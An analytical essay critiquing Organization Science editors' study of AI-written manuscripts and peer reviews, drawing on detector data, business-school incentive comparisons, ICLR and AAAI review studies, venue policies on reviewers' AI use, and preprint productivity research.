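Very little of this AI writing has appeared in the journal so far. Gartenberg and colleagues found only a few published abstracts that scored above the lowest band, all between 15% and 30%. More may appear, because the editors have invited revisions of 485 manuscripts since ChatGPT's release, and 55 of those scored above 30%. Authors may rewrite their abstracts during revision, so some of these papers could score as human when they are published.

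The editors also checked whether manuscripts they had rejected had appeared in other journals. Their account of the results contradicts itself. They first write that manuscripts in the lowest band were the most likely to be published in any journal, a statement that WashU repeated in its report on the study. Two sentences later, they write that manuscripts in the 70%+ band were the most likely to be published, at 1.9% compared with 0.8% for the lowest band.

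If the percentages are correct, the later statement is right, but it rests on very few papers. In the 70%+ band, 1.9% of 412 rejected manuscripts is 8 papers, and three fewer would lower the rate to 1.2%. The 0.8% rate is about 33 papers out of 4,180. None of the 8 appeared in a selective journal, while some manuscripts from the lowest band appeared in the best journals in the field.

The groups also cover different periods. Roughly two-fifths of the rejected manuscripts in the lowest band date from before ChatGPT, so they had at least three years to appear elsewhere. Almost all of those in the 70%+ band are more recent. Timing alone should give the lowest band the higher publication rate, so its 0.8% rate is surprising.

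The rate is so low that the search probably missed most of the papers. The editors suggest that many rejected manuscripts are still under review at other journals, but this is very unlikely for most of those rejected in 2021. Authors often change the title and abstract after a rejection, which makes it hard to match a manuscript with its published version, and the article doesn't explain how the editors did the matching. A manuscript sent unchanged straight to a less selective journal would be much easier to trace. The 1.9% may therefore partly reflect how little authors revised AI-heavy manuscripts before resubmitting them. The 8 papers show that some journals publish such manuscripts, but they are too few to show how often.

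## The comparison of schools by publication incentives

If scholars use chatbots to produce more papers because their schools count papers, AI-written submissions should have risen most at the schools that give the most weight to paper counts. Gartenberg and colleagues tested this by comparing business schools. They inferred each school's incentives from how its output changed after the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools in 2005, because schools don't announce how they reward publications.

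### The UT Dallas list

The ranking draws on a database of articles published since 1990 in the 24 journals on the list. UT Dallas' *Research Rankings Overview* explains that an article by a single author earns that author's school one point. When an article has several authors, each school gets a share, so a school with two of the four authors gets half a point. The ranking adds up each school's points over five years. An article earns the same credit regardless of its influence.

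The first ranking covered 2000–2004, and a new one has come out every year since. Schools still advertise their positions. In 2026 the University of Houston's business school announced in Bauer College's *Faculty Research Ranking Best in a Decade* that it had reached 48th place in North America.

### How the editors classified schools

The editors calculated each school's average annual output in the 24 journals for 1990–2004 and for 2005–2020. They classified schools with an above-median increase as UTD Responders. They then matched each Responder with a non-Responder that had a similar record before 2005, which gave 48 pairs.

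Suppose two schools each published five articles a year in these journals before 2005. One then averaged 15 a year and the other seven. If the median increase was six, the first school is a Responder and the second is not, and they could form a pair.

The classification uses no data from after 2020, so chatbots can't have affected it. (The editors' newsletter essay describes the change as an increase in submissions to the listed journals, but the article measures publications.)

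The editors say they saw a sharp break in some schools' publishing when the rankings appeared, but their classification doesn't require one. A school that grew steadily from 1990 to 2020 would have a much higher average in the second period even if nothing happened there in 2005. The editors call the list's introduction a "natural experiment", but every school faced the new list at the same time. The schools differed in how much their output grew afterward, which could have many causes.

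### Difference-in-differences

The editors used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed. Suppose school A counts papers for promotion and school B doesn't. Before ChatGPT, A sent the journal four manuscripts a year and B sent three. Afterward, A sends nine and B sends five. B's submissions rose by two without A's promotion rules, so those rules can explain only part of A's increase of five. Subtracting B's increase from A's leaves three manuscripts a year, the estimated effect of counting papers for promotion.

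The editors applied the same idea to all 96 schools, month by month:

Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + β × (Responderₛ × Postₜ) + εₛₜ

- **Y** is the number of manuscripts that school s submitted in month t.
- **α** is a fixed effect for each school.
- **γ** is a fixed effect for each month.
- **Responder × Post** is 1 for Responders from November 2022 onward and 0 otherwise.
- **β** is the result of interest: how much more submissions rose at Responders than at the other schools.
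- **ε** is whatever the other terms don't explain.

They ran the regression once for all submissions and once for each AI band.

The method assumes parallel trends, as *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* explains. Here, that means submissions from both groups would have changed by the same amount without the difference in incentives. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they usually check whether the groups changed similarly beforehand. The editors don't report such a check in the article or its appendix, although the journal's submission records go back to at least 2013.

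### What they found

The table gives β in manuscripts per school per month, with standard errors in parentheses. The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Submissions | All 96 schools | Without mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.101 (0.040) | 0.067 (0.036) |
| 0–15% | −0.005 (0.029) | −0.009 (0.027) |
| 15–30% | 0.060 (0.016) | 0.048 (0.015) |
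| 30–70% | 0.032 (0.010) | 0.024 (0.009) |
| 70%+ | 0.014 (0.008) | 0.007 (0.006) |

After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions rose by 0.101 more at the average Responder than at the average non-Responder, or about one extra manuscript every ten months. That adds up to about five extra manuscripts a month across the 48 Responders, with a plausible range of one to nine. The journal received about 120 manuscripts a month in this period, some 33 more than before, so the extra five are about a seventh of the rise. The true share may be smaller, because the editors don't explain how they counted manuscripts with authors at several schools, and the five include duplicates if each school was credited with the same manuscript.

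Incentives may explain more than a seventh of the rise, because non-Responders also reward publications and the comparison can't measure an effect that both groups share. The editors describe the comparison group as schools "without 'counting' incentives", but a school could count papers strictly and still be a non-Responder if its output grew little after 2005.

All of the gap between Responders and other schools comes from manuscripts with AI writing, as the editors predicted. They conclude that incentives help explain "heavy reliance" on AI in particular, but the table doesn't support that. More than half of the gap is in the 15–30% band, which did best with editors and probably contains some false positives. Across the whole journal, that band accounted for only about a third of the growth in manuscripts with AI writing. The 70%+ band accounted for about a quarter of that growth but only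 an eighth of the gap in AI-written submissions. Its coefficient is significant only at the 10% level and amounts to about eight manuscripts a year across all 48 Responders.

The results also don't show that incentives produced worse papers. The editors could check this by comparing desk-rejection rates for Responders and their matched schools, but they haven't published that comparison.

Excluding mainland China and Hong Kong removes only four schools, judging by the number of observations, but cuts the overall coefficient by a third. The remaining effect is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect for the 70%+ band is no longer significant. If all four schools were Responders, they account for about two of the five extra manuscripts a month. Chinese universities have also offered some of the best-documented cash bonuses, so the exclusion may have removed some of the strongest incentives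 along with the fastest growth in researchers.

### Could larger schools explain the gap?

The regression compares numbers of manuscripts rather than percentage changes, which is a problem if Responders already submitted more. They probably did, because the editors matched schools on their output before 2005 and then selected the Responders for growing faster.

Suppose a Responder used to send ten manuscripts a year and its matched school five. If chatbots led both to submit 40% more, the Responder would send four more and the other school two more. The regression would estimate an effect of two manuscripts a year, even though both schools increased their submissions by the same percentage.

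Scored submissions to the journal rose by about 38% after ChatGPT's release. At that rate, the entire coefficient of 0.101 could arise if the average Responder had been sending about three more manuscripts a year than its match. That seems plausible, but the editors don't publish the starting numbers. Comparing percentage changes would remove this problem.

### Are Responders schools with stronger incentives?

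A school can publish more because it pays bonuses for papers or promotes people by counting them, but also because it hires more researchers, gets richer or starts a doctoral program. The editors observed none of these causes. School fixed effects remove differences in size that stay constant, but not growth that continued after 2020. A school that was still hiring would submit more manuscripts, and some would contain AI writing simply because chatbots were now available.

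According to UT Dallas' *UTD Top 100 Business School Research Rankings™ Show Increase in Research Productivity* (2022), the top 100 schools published 5,766 articles in the listed journals in 2000–2004 and 12,651 in the latest five-year period. Articles from American schools rose by about 74%, while those from schools outside the United States rose more than sixfold, from 550 to 3,568, partly because more foreign schools entered the top 100.

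These figures also suggest that Responders were more likely to be outside the United States. Since non-native English teams took up AI writing more than other teams, some of the gap attributed to incentives could be due to language. Removing four Chinese schools would only partly fix this. Matching schools by country as well as by past output would be better.

Thiel expects the number of scholars who want to publish to keep growing "irrespective of the incentive systems of their schools". The Academy of Management, the field's main professional association, aims to grow from 21,000 members to 30,000 by 2030. Yet Thiel also says the editors found the sharpest rise at schools with strong incentives, treating the proxy for incentives as a measurement of them.

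Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives "noisy" and say the topic deserves more rigorous analysis. Random errors in classification would make the estimated effect too small, but the estimate could be too large if the measure picks up growth or language. In their newsletter essay, the editors admit that the analysis "is not perfect" but conclude that "incentives matter". Incentives probably do matter, but this comparison is weak evidence that they do.

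### More direct evidence on incentives

Lowry, Bradley, Knill and Williams estimate that an article in a top-tier journal is worth $116,000 to a business school professor, in a working paper described in The Faculty Lounge's *What B-School Faculty Are Paid For* (2025). An article in a second-tier journal is worth a third as much, and articles elsewhere have no effect on pay, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What determines business school faculty pay?* (2025). Rewards this large give authors a reason to submit to a journal like Organization Science even when they expect a rejection.

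Pay also seems to influence where people submit. *Academic publishing behavior and pay across business fields* (Garfinkel, Hammoudeh and Weston, 2024) found that finance professors gain much less in pay from publishing outside their top three journals than other business professors gain from publishing in a broader set of journals. A survey of submission choices suggested that authors respond to this difference.

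Cash bonuses are a cruder incentive. *Publish or impoverish* (2017) examined 168 policies at 100 Chinese universities and found payments per paper ranging from $30 to $165,000. Papers in Nature or Science earned the most, and 118 of the policies paid only the first author. The policies date from 1999 to 2016 and cover all fields, so they don't show what Chinese business schools pay now.

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) provides the best evidence on how such rewards affect submissions. It covers submissions to the journal *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009, when eleven of those countries introduced national incentives to publish. Like Gartenberg and colleagues, Franzoni and colleagues compared changes over time, with fixed effects for countries and years, but they observed the actual policies and estimated percentage changes.

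The new incentives were associated with 22% more submissions on average, but the increase varied widely by type of incentive. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011), submissions rose by 46% in China, South Korea and Turkey, which introduced cash bonuses. They rose by 24% where governments tied universities' funding to their research performance, and by 12% in Germany and Spain, which linked publishing to salaries or promotion. Only the last group also published more in *Science*, by 34%.

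Cash bonuses therefore produced more submissions without more publications, years before chatbots made papers easier to write. But the results for Germany and Spain complicate the editors' argument, because career rewards there were associated with more successful papers. The Responder classification can't distinguish a school that pays cash for each article from one that promotes people who publish well.

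Franzoni and colleagues warn that they studied only one journal and couldn't test causality. Countries that introduced incentives may have changed their research systems in other ways, and two countries are a small sample for drawing conclusions about career rewards. Cash bonuses were also associated with lower acceptance rates, but that result was no longer significant after they controlled for international collaboration and the makeup of the journal's editorial board.

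The effects of incentives may not last. *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* (2019) cites research finding that performance-based funding increased the number of publications for only a few years and had no average effect on quality. If business schools responded to the UT Dallas list in a similar way, their growth after 2005 could be a poor guide to their incentives in 2022.

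### Why universities keep counting

In AACSB's *Rethinking the Research Model*, researchers who surveyed 234 marketing professors and 22 deans, associate deans and business practitioners concluded that schools' reward systems put too much weight on the number of publications. Schools still count publications partly because the alternatives are difficult. Organization Science notes in the newsletter essay that even scholars have trouble with work outside their specialty, for example when a sociologist reads a finance paper or an economist reads an ethnography.

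Rankings strengthen this tendency because they affect student demand, fundraising and hiring. A school that wants to rise in the UT Dallas ranking needs more articles in the 24 journals, so its promotion committees look for people who can produce them. Those people later write letters evaluating candidates at other schools, and they may apply the same standard.

Counts can also protect scholars from biased judgments. Pierce told WashU that many public schools use them for this reason. He also said it was hard to blame junior scholars for choosing quantity over quality if that is what schools reward. A committee that reads the papers instead of counting them needs far more time and has to defend a subjective decision.

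A recent change to another journal list could provide a better test of the editors' theory, because researchers would know which incentive changed and when. In Organization Science's *Lists, Editors, and Jeff Buckley*, Pierce reports that the Financial Times had dropped the Journal of Business Ethics, Organization Studies and Human Relations from its list, and added the American Sociological Review, Psychological Science and the Academy of Management Annals. Researchers could ask schools whether they count the list for promotion or pay, then compare how submissions from those schools and others to the six journals changed. If rewarding publication in listed journals drives AI-written submissions, these should rise at the added journals and fall at the dropped ones, mainly among authors whose schools use the list. The journals would have to share their submission data.

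## AI writing in peer reviews

Reviewers at Organization Science have used chatbots less than authors have. Gartenberg and colleagues report that over 30% of recent reviews scored above 15% on Pangram's scale, compared with a majority of recent manuscripts. Reviews scoring 30–70% were the fastest-growing group.

The 70%+ band is small. To check one of their charts, the editors used a random sample of 118 human-written reviews, apparently to match the number in this band. If reviews arrived at a steady rate, 118 would be about 2% of the text reviews since ChatGPT's release.

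A review's score is easier to interpret than an abstract's. The average review is about 1,120 words long, or about three of Pangram's windows, so its score is closer to the share of AI text. The figures exclude the 21% of reviews submitted as PDFs.

### How common it is elsewhere

AI writing was much more common in reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's detector on them and classified 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated and over half as showing some AI involvement. Emi works for Pangram, but the detector labeled none of the conference's 2022 reviews fully AI-generated, so false positives can't explain the result.

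Timing explains part of the gap between 21% and 2%. The ICLR reviews all date from late 2025, whereas the Organization Science figure is an average over more than three years. AI researchers may also be quicker to use chatbots than management scholars.

Surveys also show high rates of AI use among reviewers. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, according to *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). The rate was 77% in China and 31% in North America, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025) reports that 32% of physical scientists had used generative AI when reviewing. A 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley found that 12% of researchers had done so.

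These are percentages of people, so they aren't directly comparable with a detector's percentages of texts. A reviewer who has a chatbot summarize a manuscript but writes the review alone would count as a user in the survey, but Pangram would detect no AI writing in the review. The survey figure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who always uses one. According to UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?*, the most common use among the physical scientists was editing for grammar and flow. If management scholars are similar, many reviews in the 30–70% band may contain a human's judgments in a chatbot's words.

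### What the reviews emphasize

Gartenberg and colleagues measured what each review was about by counting words from five lists:

- **Theory:** "theory", "mechanism", "framework", "construct", "proposition" and similar words.
- **Contribution:** "research gap", "implications", "significance" and "contribution".
- **Clarity:** "readable", "well-written", "rewrite", "confusing".
- **Data:** "sample", "experiment", "panel", "longitudinal".
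- **Empirics:** "regression", "estimate", "exogenous", "identification".

They converted the counts to shares so that long and short reviews could be compared. If a review contains 20 theory words, 10 data words and 10 clarity words, its theory share is 50%.

The editors used fixed effects for both manuscripts and reviewers, in effect comparing reviews of the same manuscript after allowing for what each reviewer usually emphasizes. A simple comparison of AI and human reviews could mislead, because a manuscript with weak theory will attract comments on theory from everyone, and some reviewers write mostly about theory whatever they are reading. This design is stronger than anything in the editors' analysis of manuscripts, although it can't use a manuscript with only one text review or a reviewer who wrote only one. It covers 7,208 reviews for the topics and 7,570 for readability and length.

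The table gives the estimated difference between a review scoring 1 and one scoring 0. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | +0.251 SD | 0.04 to 0.46 |
| Contribution | +0.127 SD | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Clarity | −0.016 SD | −0.22 to 0.19 |
| Data | −0.279 SD | −0.49 to −0.07 |
| Empirics | −0.102 SD | −0.31 to 0.11 |
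| Readability | −2.388 SD | −2.61 to −2.17 |
| Length | +27 words | −68 to 121 |

The topic shifts are modest. At a score of 1, which is rare, a review with an average emphasis on theory would move up to about the 60th percentile, and one with an average emphasis on data would move down to about the 39th. The evidence is also weaker than the stars in the editors' table suggest. Testing five topics makes a false positive more likely, and after a standard correction for this, both the theory and data results narrowly miss significance.

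Vocabulary could explain some of the shift toward theory. "Framework" and "mechanism" are on the theory list, so a chatbot that uses such words often would raise a review's theory share even if it made the same criticisms as a human. Reviewers' reasons for using a chatbot could also contribute. A reviewer who felt unqualified to judge a manuscript's statistics might both ask a chatbot for help and say little about the data. Reviewer fixed effects control for a person's usual habits but not for circumstances specific to one review.

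The readability result is much stronger. A review of average readability would become harder to read than about 99% of reviews. This is good evidence that the same person's writing gets denser when they use AI, because a review normally has one author. The editors' same-author comparison of abstracts was uncertain because most papers have several. Formatting may exaggerate the effect, since Emi notes that AI reviews are full of short bold headings, which readability software could run together with the sentences that follow.

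Gartenberg and colleagues say that "heavily AI-generated reviews" drove a sharp decline in review quality since ChatGPT's release. The 70%+ band contains too few reviews to explain that decline. If it contains 2% of reviews and each is 2.4 SD harder to read, it lowers average readability by only about 0.05 SD. Including the other bands, the effect on recent reviews could be about 0.3 SD, if 30% of them contain AI writing and those have an average AI score of 0.45.

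AI reviews at Organization Science were about as long as human ones, whereas Emi found that AI reviews at ICLR were longer. This is probably because management scholars already write long reviews. Human reviews at ICLR averaged 454 words, well under half the average at Organization Science, in a sample collected for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026).

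Word counts can't show whether a criticism is correct, important or specific, so a review could cover an ordinary mix of topics and still be wrong about all of them. "The sample is excellent" and "the sample can't support this claim" add equally to the data share, and the clarity list includes both "well-written" and "confusing".

### Are AI reviews narrower?

The editors base their claim that AI reviews are "much narrower" than human ones mainly on a chart made with principal component analysis. Each review has five topic shares, which a flat chart cannot show directly, so the analysis combines them into new scales. The first scale captures as much of the difference between reviews as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains.

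The editors plotted reviews written after ChatGPT's release on two scales, one running from data and empirics to theory, and the other from substance (theory and data) to presentation (clarity and contribution). They included only reviews that scored either 0 or above 70% for AI writing, and drew an ellipse around about 95% of each group. The ellipse for AI reviews was smaller, so their mix of topics varied less from one review to the next.

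The smaller ellipse for AI reviews shows that they vary less from one another, not that each one covers fewer topics. Suppose one human reviewer writes only about theory, another only about data and a third only about clarity, while three chatbots each divide their comments evenly among all three topics. Each chatbot's review would be broader than any of the human ones, but the chatbots' reviews would sit close together on the chart while the human reviews would be far apart.

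Some of the extra spread among human reviews may also be noise. If a reviewer tends to use theory words 40% of the time, the share in a short review with ten listed words will typically be off by about 15 percentage points by chance, compared with about 5 points in a review with 100. Human reviews varied much more in length than AI reviews in the ICLR sample of Fichtl and colleagues, where the standard deviation was about half the average length for human reviews but only 7% for GPT-5 reviews. If Organization Science has many very short human reviews, they would enlarge the human ellipse even if reviewers' interests were no more varied. The chart also doesn't adjust for manuscripts or reviewers, and the 118 AI reviews could come from a small group of people with similar interests.

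Other research does find that AI reviews resemble one another slightly more than other reviews do. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared numerical representations of the text of all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, using Pangram's labels to identify the fully AI-generated ones. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest, and the gap appeared in all 21 subject areas.

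The gap in similarity between AI and human reviews was much larger when Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 of the papers. The similarity of reviews across papers was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for human reviewers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%. The smaller gap among the real reviews suggests that people who submit AI text guide the chatbot or edit what it writes. These measures reflect both wording and substance, so part of the similarity comes from a shared style.

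*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing individual criticisms. Three AI models reviewed the original manuscripts of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, mostly Nature Communications, for which the manuscripts and human reviews were public. The overlap in criticisms was 21% between AI reviewers but only 3% between human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review.

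Yet a single AI reviewer covered the human reviewers' concerns roughly as well as another person would. On a separate measure, it raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, while another human raised 25.8%. An earlier study of GPT-4, which Fichtl and colleagues cite, also found that AI feedback overlapped with human feedback about as much as two human reviews overlapped with each other.

The findings mostly fit with this kind of research, though Gartenberg and colleagues present their result as a contrast to it. An AI review can match as many of a human reviewer's concerns as a second human would, even if several AI reviews repeat each other. Human reviewers also seldom make the same points, so an AI review can match their level of overlap by sharing only a few points with a human review. The effect on a journal depends on how many of a manuscript's reviewers use chatbots. If one of three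 does, the authors may lose little variety in their feedback, but if all three do, they may get much the same review three times.

Fichtl and colleagues found that AI reviews can be broader simply because they are longer. They had three models review 50 ICLR submissions and 31 papers from Nature Communications. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, compared with 27% for a single human. But it made a median of 36 points per review, while humans made 11. When the researchers limited each AI review to the average number of weaknesses a human reviewer raised, GPT-5 did about as well as a human.

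Studies conflict on what AI reviews emphasize. AI reviews at Organization Science contained less about data than human reviews, but Fichtl and colleagues found that AI reviewers asked for additional experiments or analyses more often than humans did, while humans more often asked for clarifications and changes to the text. This may be because chatbots exaggerate the usual demands of each field. Management journals put great weight on theoretical contribution, and machine-learning reviewers routinely ask for more experiments. The studies also used different methods. The Organization Science editors used a list of data-related words, and a request for "further analysis" may contain none of them.

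### How good the criticisms are

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on quality. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the AI and human reviews of the 82 papers. The scientists judged, in order, whether each criticism was correct, significant, and supported with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human reviewer.

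Kim and colleagues gave the AI reviewers an advantage in this comparison by limiting them to five criticisms per paper, which let them pick their strongest. Human reviewers averaged 8.8, probably including small corrections that the authors would want but nobody would call significant. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Most of their mistakes came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or treating minor issues as serious.

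Authors and reviewers also liked AI reviews in a large trial at AAAI-26, another major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labeled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. But respondents also thought AI reviews contained more technical errors and put too much emphasis on minor issues.

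These ratings measure satisfaction more than accuracy. Participation was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews were AI-generated. The AI reviews also contained no scores or recommendations, so authors could not resent the AI for a low score as they might a human reviewer. Authors indeed preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and senior committee members did. Among those reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would likely have caught.

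Both projects used systems carefully designed for reviewing. Kim and colleagues gave their AI reviewers each paper's supplementary files and code, and the AAAI system worked in several stages, including a critique of its own draft. A reviewer at Organization Science who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot may get a much worse review. The two projects therefore show what AI reviewing can do, while the Organization Science data show some of what happens when individual reviewers use chatbots as they like.

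Chatbots can also help people improve their own reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with almost 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. About half the reviews were randomly assigned to an AI system that could send the reviewer private suggestions, mostly requests to make vague comments more specific. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement is probably smaller.

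Another weakness of AI reviewers is that they give higher scores to papers rewritten by AI, even when the research hasn't changed. When Baumann and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite papers in response to an AI review, AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. An author could do this in minutes without breaking any conference's rules.

### Effects on editorial decisions

Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether AI reviews made rejection more likely for 3,470 manuscripts that had passed desk review. They used the average Pangram score of each manuscript's reviews and controlled for the manuscript's own AI score and the quarter. The coefficient was 0.033 (standard error 0.061). Adding fixed effects for the editor-in-chief and the senior editor raised it only to 0.046.

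If all of a manuscript's reviews were fully AI-generated, the 95% range for its chance of rejection would run from about 9 percentage points lower to 15 points higher than with human reviews. One fully AI-generated review out of three would change the average score by only a third as much, so its effect would lie between −3 and +5 points. A single AI review is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, but the effect is much less certain for manuscripts whose reviewers all relied on chatbots, which are probably very rare. The editors got similar results for manuscripts with at least one review in the 70%+ band.

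They think it "very likely" that editors ignore AI reviews and rely on their own judgment or the human reviewers. Thiel sees the same result as a sign that AI reviews aren't systematically distorting outcomes, and as a mild argument for a transparent AI system run by the journal. Thiel also assumes that reviewers check what they submit and stand by it, and compares AI reviewers with tired, overloaded humans rather than ideal ones.

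The unchanged rejection rate is weak evidence that editors discount AI reviews or that those reviews do no harm. Editors could give AI reviews their full attention, and the rate would stay the same if those reviews recommended rejection about as often as human ones. The total number of rejections also wouldn't change if bad reviews led editors to reject ten good papers and invite revisions of ten weak ones. AI reviews can also waste authors' time after the decision, when they have to answer every comment in a revision.

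The journal could test the editors' explanation with data it already has, because reviewers recommend a decision along with their comments. If editors discount AI reviews, their decisions should agree less often with the recommendations in those reviews than with the recommendations in other reviews of the same manuscripts.

Evidence from conferences gives the editors' explanation some support. Biswas and colleagues report that at AAAI-26, where the label was visible, only 13.8% of reviewers and senior committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation. At ICLR, Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted acceptance better than the scores in AI reviews did. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores and 50% for guessing. But papers had about four reviews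 each, most of them human, so the human averages were less noisy.

AI reviews at ICLR were also slightly more generous. Fully human reviews gave an average score of about 4.1, and fully AI-generated ones 4.4, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Many reviewers who submitted AI-generated reviews probably chose the score themselves or told the chatbot what they thought of the paper, though Emi infers that they were handing over their judgment as well as the writing. When researchers let AI models score ICLR papers on their own, the averages were far higher: 6.1 to 7.3 for Baumann and colleagues, and 6.8 to 7.9 for Fichtl and colleagues. If reviewers had copied such scores, the AI reviews would have averaged well above 4.4.

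The experiment at ICLR 2025 is the only one of these studies that can isolate an effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers whose reviewers were eligible for AI suggestions and 30.8% of the others, a difference that Thakkar and colleagues found was not statistically significant. That is reassuring about AI feedback to human reviewers, but it doesn't apply to reviews that a chatbot wrote.

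### What reviewers are allowed to do

Rules differ widely between fields. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues checked the policies of 63 leading AI conferences and 48 medical journals:

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Conferences that partly allow AI mostly permit it for help with language. Of the 18 medical journals that partly allow it, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript to an AI tool. Publishers that restrict AI usually say that manuscripts are confidential and that reviewers should be accountable for their judgments. The survey didn't include management journals, but Thiel describes the current standard as not using AI at all. Thiel finds this odd when so many authors have already given their own work to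 chatbots, and suggests that journals ask authors to consent to AI-assisted review.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried something similar. Authors chose whether their reviewers could use AI to understand the paper and polish the review or had to avoid it entirely. The organizers used watermarked PDFs to detect reviewers who broke a no-AI rule they had agreed to. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organizers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result, around 2% of submissions. Baumann and colleagues still call such a policy impossible to enforce. That seems right for someone who copies a few paragraphs into a chatbot, but the rejections show that organizers can catch the most careless offenders.

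Over a fifth of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were fully AI-generated, despite its rules on AI use. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for the result. According to Emi's summary of the guidelines, reviewers could use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review might violate the code of ethics, because they would be presenting someone else's opinion as their own and breaching confidentiality. The conference could reject a reviewer's own papers for false claims, invented references or other signs of careless AI use, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

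IOP Publishing notes that the physical scientists in its survey also used AI in peer review even though many publishers forbid it, and that it is often hard to tell whether a chatbot wrote a review or only improved its grammar. Of those surveyed, 41% were positive about AI in peer review and 37% were negative, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘polarised’ over use of AI in peer review*.

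## Evidence from other journals, preprint servers and conferences

Organization Science is one selective journal in one field, so its experience may not be typical. No other journal seems to have published data on both the AI scores of its submissions and its editors' decisions on them. Most of the evidence from elsewhere consists of paper counts or estimates of how many papers contain AI writing, and only a little of it concerns quality.

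### Do authors who use AI write more papers?

The largest study of output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Keigo Kusumegi of Cornell University and five colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). SSRN is the closest of the three to management research.

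To detect AI writing, the researchers compared word frequencies in abstracts from before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts. They treated each author as an AI user from the month of that author's first flagged abstract, and compared the change in users' output with that of similar non-users. Users posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv after adopting AI, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The editors of Organization Science cite a 36% increase, which is the arXiv figure and the lowest of the three.

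These increases are probably too large, because the researchers' method of dating adoption depends on output. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the month before an author's first flagged abstract contains, by definition, no flagged abstracts. The study used this month as its baseline, but months without flags tend to be ones in which an author posted unusually few papers, since an author who posts many is likely to have at least one flagged.

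Suppose an author's output varies randomly around a steady average, and a useless detector flags each paper with probability p, whether or not AI wrote it. In the simplest model, the author's average output in the month before the first flag is only (1 − p) times the normal level. Output then returns to normal, which looks like an increase of

1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1

If the detector flags 20% of papers, output appears to rise by 25% even though nothing has changed.

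Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors for whom AI had no effect on output. The method still showed a statistically significant increase in output 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random. They repeated the arXiv analysis with real preprints and found an increase of about 43%. When they replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word ("data", "paper" or "find"), the increase was about 45%. Flagging abstracts at random gave an increase of 35%, and applying the original type of detector to a period before ChatGPT existed gave 12%.

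Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the flaw is real, but argue that it explains only part of the increase. The size of the false increase depends on how many papers are flagged, so they randomly flagged papers at the same rate as their detector, 14.7%. The increase with the detector was still about 13% larger than with random flags, and 20% larger when they used a stricter threshold for AI writing.

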